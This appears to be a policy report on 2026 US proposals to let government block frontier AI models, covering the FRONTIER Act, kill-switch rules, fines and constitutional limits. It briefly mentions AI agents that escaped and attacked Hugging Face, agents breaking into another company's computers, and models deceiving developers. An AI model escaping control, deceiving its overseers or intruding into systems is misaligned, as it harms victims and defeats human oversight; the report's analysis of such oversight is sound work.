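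The thresholds raise a more practical problem. The attack on Hugging Face in July injured nobody, and Amodei wrote that the economic damage was minimal. To block the agents responsible under the draft, Commerce would have had to show that they posed an imminent risk of something far worse. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could be catastrophic, but a concern about the next model would not justify blocking the one that escaped.

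Cimino defended the thresholds by saying that Anthropic took them from California's SB 53 and that companies would remain liable for smaller harms. But SB 53 uses the thresholds to define which risks developers must assess and report, so setting them high mainly limits paperwork, while in the draft it limits the government's power to stop a model. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them.

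### OpenAI's plan for government testing

OpenAI also published a proposal in June 2026, with more emphasis on government testing. According to a commentary by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the proposal would make a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The institute criticizes OpenAI for listing obligations without explaining which must be in place before the others can work.

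A stronger testing center would give officials better evidence, but testing alone would not let them stop a release. Officials who found a dangerous model would still have to persuade its developer to hold it back, or turn to laws such as export controls. Under Anthropic's June framework, by contrast, the agency could seek a block but could not base it on its own tests. OpenAI's 20 October letter to Newsom supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but did not endorse court orders to block risky models.

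## The bills before the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted four bills that would let the federal government stop a frontier model, but none had become law. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, they turned part of a 269-page discussion draft into legislation in only seven weeks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its energy and science committees. Trahan announced a revised version in November, but the procedure and penalties described below are those of the July bill.

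### How an emergency order would work

The July text, which Rep. Trahan's office published, lets the Secretary of Commerce block the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This test is easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's October draft. The bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must exist now or soon, though the disaster itself may be further off. On that reading, the Secretary could call Company A's model a present risk if it can already guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but every dangerous model in use would also qualify.

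Suppose the evaluator that Company A hired reports this danger. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, before anyone had finished a technical assessment. Normally Company A would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. The order would take effect on delivery. Company A would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide.

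A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must issue a final order, which requires written findings and lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal requires new findings based on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and let the developer see the information behind it. These protections are limited. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses makes the decision. Until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order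 stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

Company A might therefore wait 40 days before a judge looked at the evidence. If its model earned $200 million a month after costs, the company would lose about $270 million during the wait. Under Anthropic's draft, it would keep that income until a judge ruled.

An order can take the whole model offline or only block certain users or uses, and it can apply only until the developer adds a particular safeguard. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers versions made by retraining, compressing or merging the blocked model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. That closes the most obvious ways around a block. The order binds affiliated companies and anyone who knowingly helps the developer defy it, which could include a data-center operator.

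In the June dispute over Fable and Mythos, these rules would have required the Secretary to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and send a copy to four congressional committees within three days. Anthropic's best argument, that weaker models could find the same flaws, might have failed because the bill excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Elsewhere the bill refers to assistance that is "not publicly available" without adding that condition, so Anthropic could have argued that help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available.

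The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason. The June letter cited export law and gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, so the government could have claimed that it wasn't acting on catastrophic risk. A developer could sue, but it would have to prove the official's real reason.

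### Duties that apply before an emergency

The July bill uses revenue only to decide which duties a company has. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, publish a report on each new model and obey emergency orders. A developer counts as "large" if, over three years and together with its affiliates, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must also write and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. If its revenue is above $5 billion and its spending above $10 billion, it must also hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer that spent $5 billion but sold nothing would have neither set of extra duties, however dangerous its internal models were.

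The licensed evaluator judges whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $300 billion disaster would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $3 billion. A large developer could easily forecast benefits that large, and the people killed in the disaster might not be the ones who had benefited.

The Commerce Department must revoke an evaluator's license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, although the developer still chooses which one to hire. Victims of a disaster could sue an evaluator only for willful misconduct.

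If an evaluator finds the precautions inadequate but the danger is not imminent, the developer must explain in writing how it will respond, and the evaluator gives an opinion on whether the planned response is enough. The July text does not expressly require the developer to withhold the model in the meantime. But the Attorney General could ask a court to make the developer follow its own safety framework, which might forbid the release.

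The incident rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The July bill also restored a duty, left out of the June draft, to report models that deceive their developers.

### What the daily fines would deter

No fine in the July FRONTIER Act depends on revenue. The fine for breaking an ordinary duty, such as the duty to follow the safety framework, is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The fine is $10,000 a day for operating without a current registration and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would reportedly allow fines of up to $20 million a day, also regardless of revenue.

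In the running example, Company A would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, and Company B would gain $100 million. The table shows the maximum penalty each could face for a single violation lasting 60 days. For comparison, the last row uses the daily rate in the EU's Digital Markets Act, 5% of average daily revenue.

| Daily penalty | Company A, 60 days | Company B, 60 days |
|---|---|---|
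| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $60 million | $60 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $600 million | $600 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5% of average daily revenue | $411 million | $4.1 million |

None of these fines would cancel Company A's $2 billion gain. It could defy a provisional order for 45 days and a final order for another 90, pay $1.35 billion, and still keep $650 million. The fine for an ordinary violation would take more than five years to reach $2 billion. Company B would lose its whole gain after defying an order for ten days, and after 50 days the fine would equal its annual revenue.

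A daily fine linked to revenue is not always tougher than a fixed one. At the European rate, the daily penalty would exceed $10 million only for a company with annual revenue above $73 billion. Apple's revenue is far above that level, while Company A's is below it.

The $10 million daily penalty works better when only ordinary sales are at stake. A model that earns $200 million a month brings in about $6.7 million a day, so a developer that kept selling it despite an order would lose money. A developer might still accept the fine for a model that earned more or gave it a lasting lead over its rivals.

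For a company like A, the criminal penalty is therefore the stronger deterrent. Anyone who willfully defies an emergency order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The threat of prison is the same for an executive whether the company earns $500 million or $50 billion. Prosecutors could prove willfulness more easily than in most corporate cases, because the company would have received the order. But they would have to be willing to charge executives and able to arrest them, and they could not arrest executives who stayed in China.

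The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce an order. The judge would have to grant an injunction once the government showed that the company had disobeyed the order or was about to. A company that then disobeyed the injunction would be in contempt of court. Judges can impose rising fines for contempt and jail people until they comply.

None of this applies to ordinary violations, which carry no prison sentence under the July bill. If Company A skipped the tests in its framework and no emergency order followed, it would face only the penalty of $1 million a day and a possible injunction.

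### Kill switches, licenses and government testers

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democratic representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Developers would need a way to carry out the order. The July FRONTIER Act assumes they have one but doesn't require it. If Congress passed both bills, a developer could argue that FRONTIER's exclusive procedure left Homeland Security with no power over imminent catastrophic risks, unless the Kill Switch Act expressly mentioned that procedure.

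On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Two weeks later, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act around the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison does not mention any fine linked to revenue.

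| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without approval | Allowed | Forbidden | Only after government testing |
| Who tests the model | Private evaluators | Private evaluators | Government evaluators |
| Party support | Democrats | Democrats | Both parties |

The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state frontier AI laws. The most important reported change in the revised bill is that it leaves stronger state laws in force. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, possibly because of this change, but Trahan says the two of them are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

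MONITOR would create a full approval system for model releases. In the September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Requiring approval makes violations much easier to prove, because the government would only have to show that a company released a model without approval, not that the model was dangerous. But developers of safe models would lose revenue while they waited for review. If a review took 60 days, a developer whose model would earn $200 million a month would lose $400 million.

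The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would avoid the main weakness of private ones, who depend on developers for their next contract. But the government would have to hire them, and an agency may have few people for this work, as Europe's AI Office does.

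SAFE is also the only one of the three bills that directly limits how fast AI can improve. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies set and obey limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the resources they put into developing them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would cover work inside companies, which a block on release doesn't affect.

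The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers again, the victim could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator to act. Damages grow with the harm rather than the developer's revenue, so Company A and Company B would owe the same amount for the same attack, though neither could pay for a $300 billion disaster.

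### Constitutional limits on large fines

If Congress added revenue-linked fines to one of these bills, developers would probably challenge them under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. It refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 in cash that a man had tried to take out of the country without declaring it. The money was lawful, and the government had lost only the information that it was leaving the country.

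A developer that missed a safety report could use the same argument, because it also withheld information without hurting anyone. At 10% of revenue, Company A's fine would be $5 billion. The government could answer that the missing information concerned a risk of mass death. If the developer had also released an untested model whose expected harm was $3 billion, the fine would look much less disproportionate. A large percentage is therefore easier to defend for a dangerous release than for a missed report.

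The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations. Colorado's highest court ruled in 2019 that it does, in the case of a motel operator that owed $841,200 in daily fines for failing to insure its workers. The court also held that judges should decide whether each day's fine is excessive, not whether the total is. Under that approach, a court would ask whether $10 million is excessive for one day of defying a safety order, even if the company ended up owing $1.35 billion. Federal courts don't have to follow the Colorado ruling.

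American law already bases some fines on sales. Federal sentencing guidelines start the calculation of a corporate price-fixing fine at 20% of the affected sales. Because that figure is based on sales tied to the offense, it is easier to defend as proportionate than a share of a conglomerate's worldwide revenue.

The Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in many civil cases, limits who can impose a fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had imposed a $300,000 penalty for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the defendant had a right to a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish and deter and the charge closely resembled fraud claims that juries had traditionally decided.

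A US agency would therefore be open to legal challenge if it worked like the European Commission, which investigates a company, decides the case and sets the fine. The government could reply that in 1977 the Supreme Court let a workplace safety agency impose fines without a jury because Congress had created entirely new duties, and that a duty to test frontier models is also new. The majority in *Jarkesy* held that the 1977 decision did not control that case but did not overrule it, so the outcome for AI is uncertain.

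The July FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the Attorney General or a state attorney general to sue for penalties in court. Under a 1987 Supreme Court decision, a jury would decide whether the developer had broken the law and a judge would set the amount. The jury could not reconsider whether a blocked model was dangerous, because the bill forbids reopening a final order in an enforcement case.

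*Jarkesy* concerned monetary penalties, so it doesn't stop an agency from blocking a release itself. Congress may therefore find it easier to let an agency block a model than to let it fine the developer. But a block can be challenged as a prior restraint on speech, and FRONTIER is open to that challenge because it makes the developer go to court.

### Whether federal law should override state laws

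Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and states with "onerous" laws risked losing some broadband funding, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

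Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their July bill was narrower but had no end date. It would have stopped states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted.

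The bill would have left general laws in place, so California could have continued its lawsuit against OpenAI. States might also have kept some power to block models, because the bill's list of forbidden subjects includes approval as a condition of release but not court orders to stop a dangerous model. California could perhaps still have let its attorney general seek such an order, as Anthropic proposed in October, but the bill would have ruled out the state audits meant to supply the evidence.

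Supporters of a federal override want developers to face one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of the July bill, praised it for offering uniform standards instead of a patchwork from fifty states, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The bill would also have raised the maximum penalty from SB 53's $1 million per violation to $1 million per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could have sued to collect it.

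However, states would have depended on federal officials to enforce the law seriously. If the US Attorney General sued a developer, no state could sue it over the same violations while that case continued, and any such state case already under way would stop. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and settle it for a small sum. States also could not add stricter rules if Commerce wrote lenient ones.

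Republicans are divided too. Trump administration officials want federal law to override state rules, but Texas Republican Chip Roy calls that a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The Senate talks and the next Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. Courts would then have to decide what counts as reasonable care in developing a frontier model, and critics of California's SB 1047 had said they could not predict what courts would decide. The bill would give developers uniform rules and safety advocates a way to block releases, but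 the talks stalled. Opponents also blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

The same month, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In 2025 the two had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid companies to release covered models unless they took part in federal testing, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The minimum would prevent a court from reducing the fine to a token amount, but it is the same for every company.

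The House was also slow. Committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help bills that leave state laws alone. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, which is a first step toward the support it would need. The sponsors of all three December proposals have left out an override of state laws, the most obvious concession to offer the White House.

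Even if Congress acted quickly, most of the new rules would not take effect soon. If it passed SAFE in June 2027, most of the law would take effect around December 2028. Under the July version of FRONTIER, developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. Both proposals would allow emergency orders almost immediately. For a year or more, the Secretary of Commerce could therefore block a model but would not yet have most of the tests and reports needed to decide when to do so.
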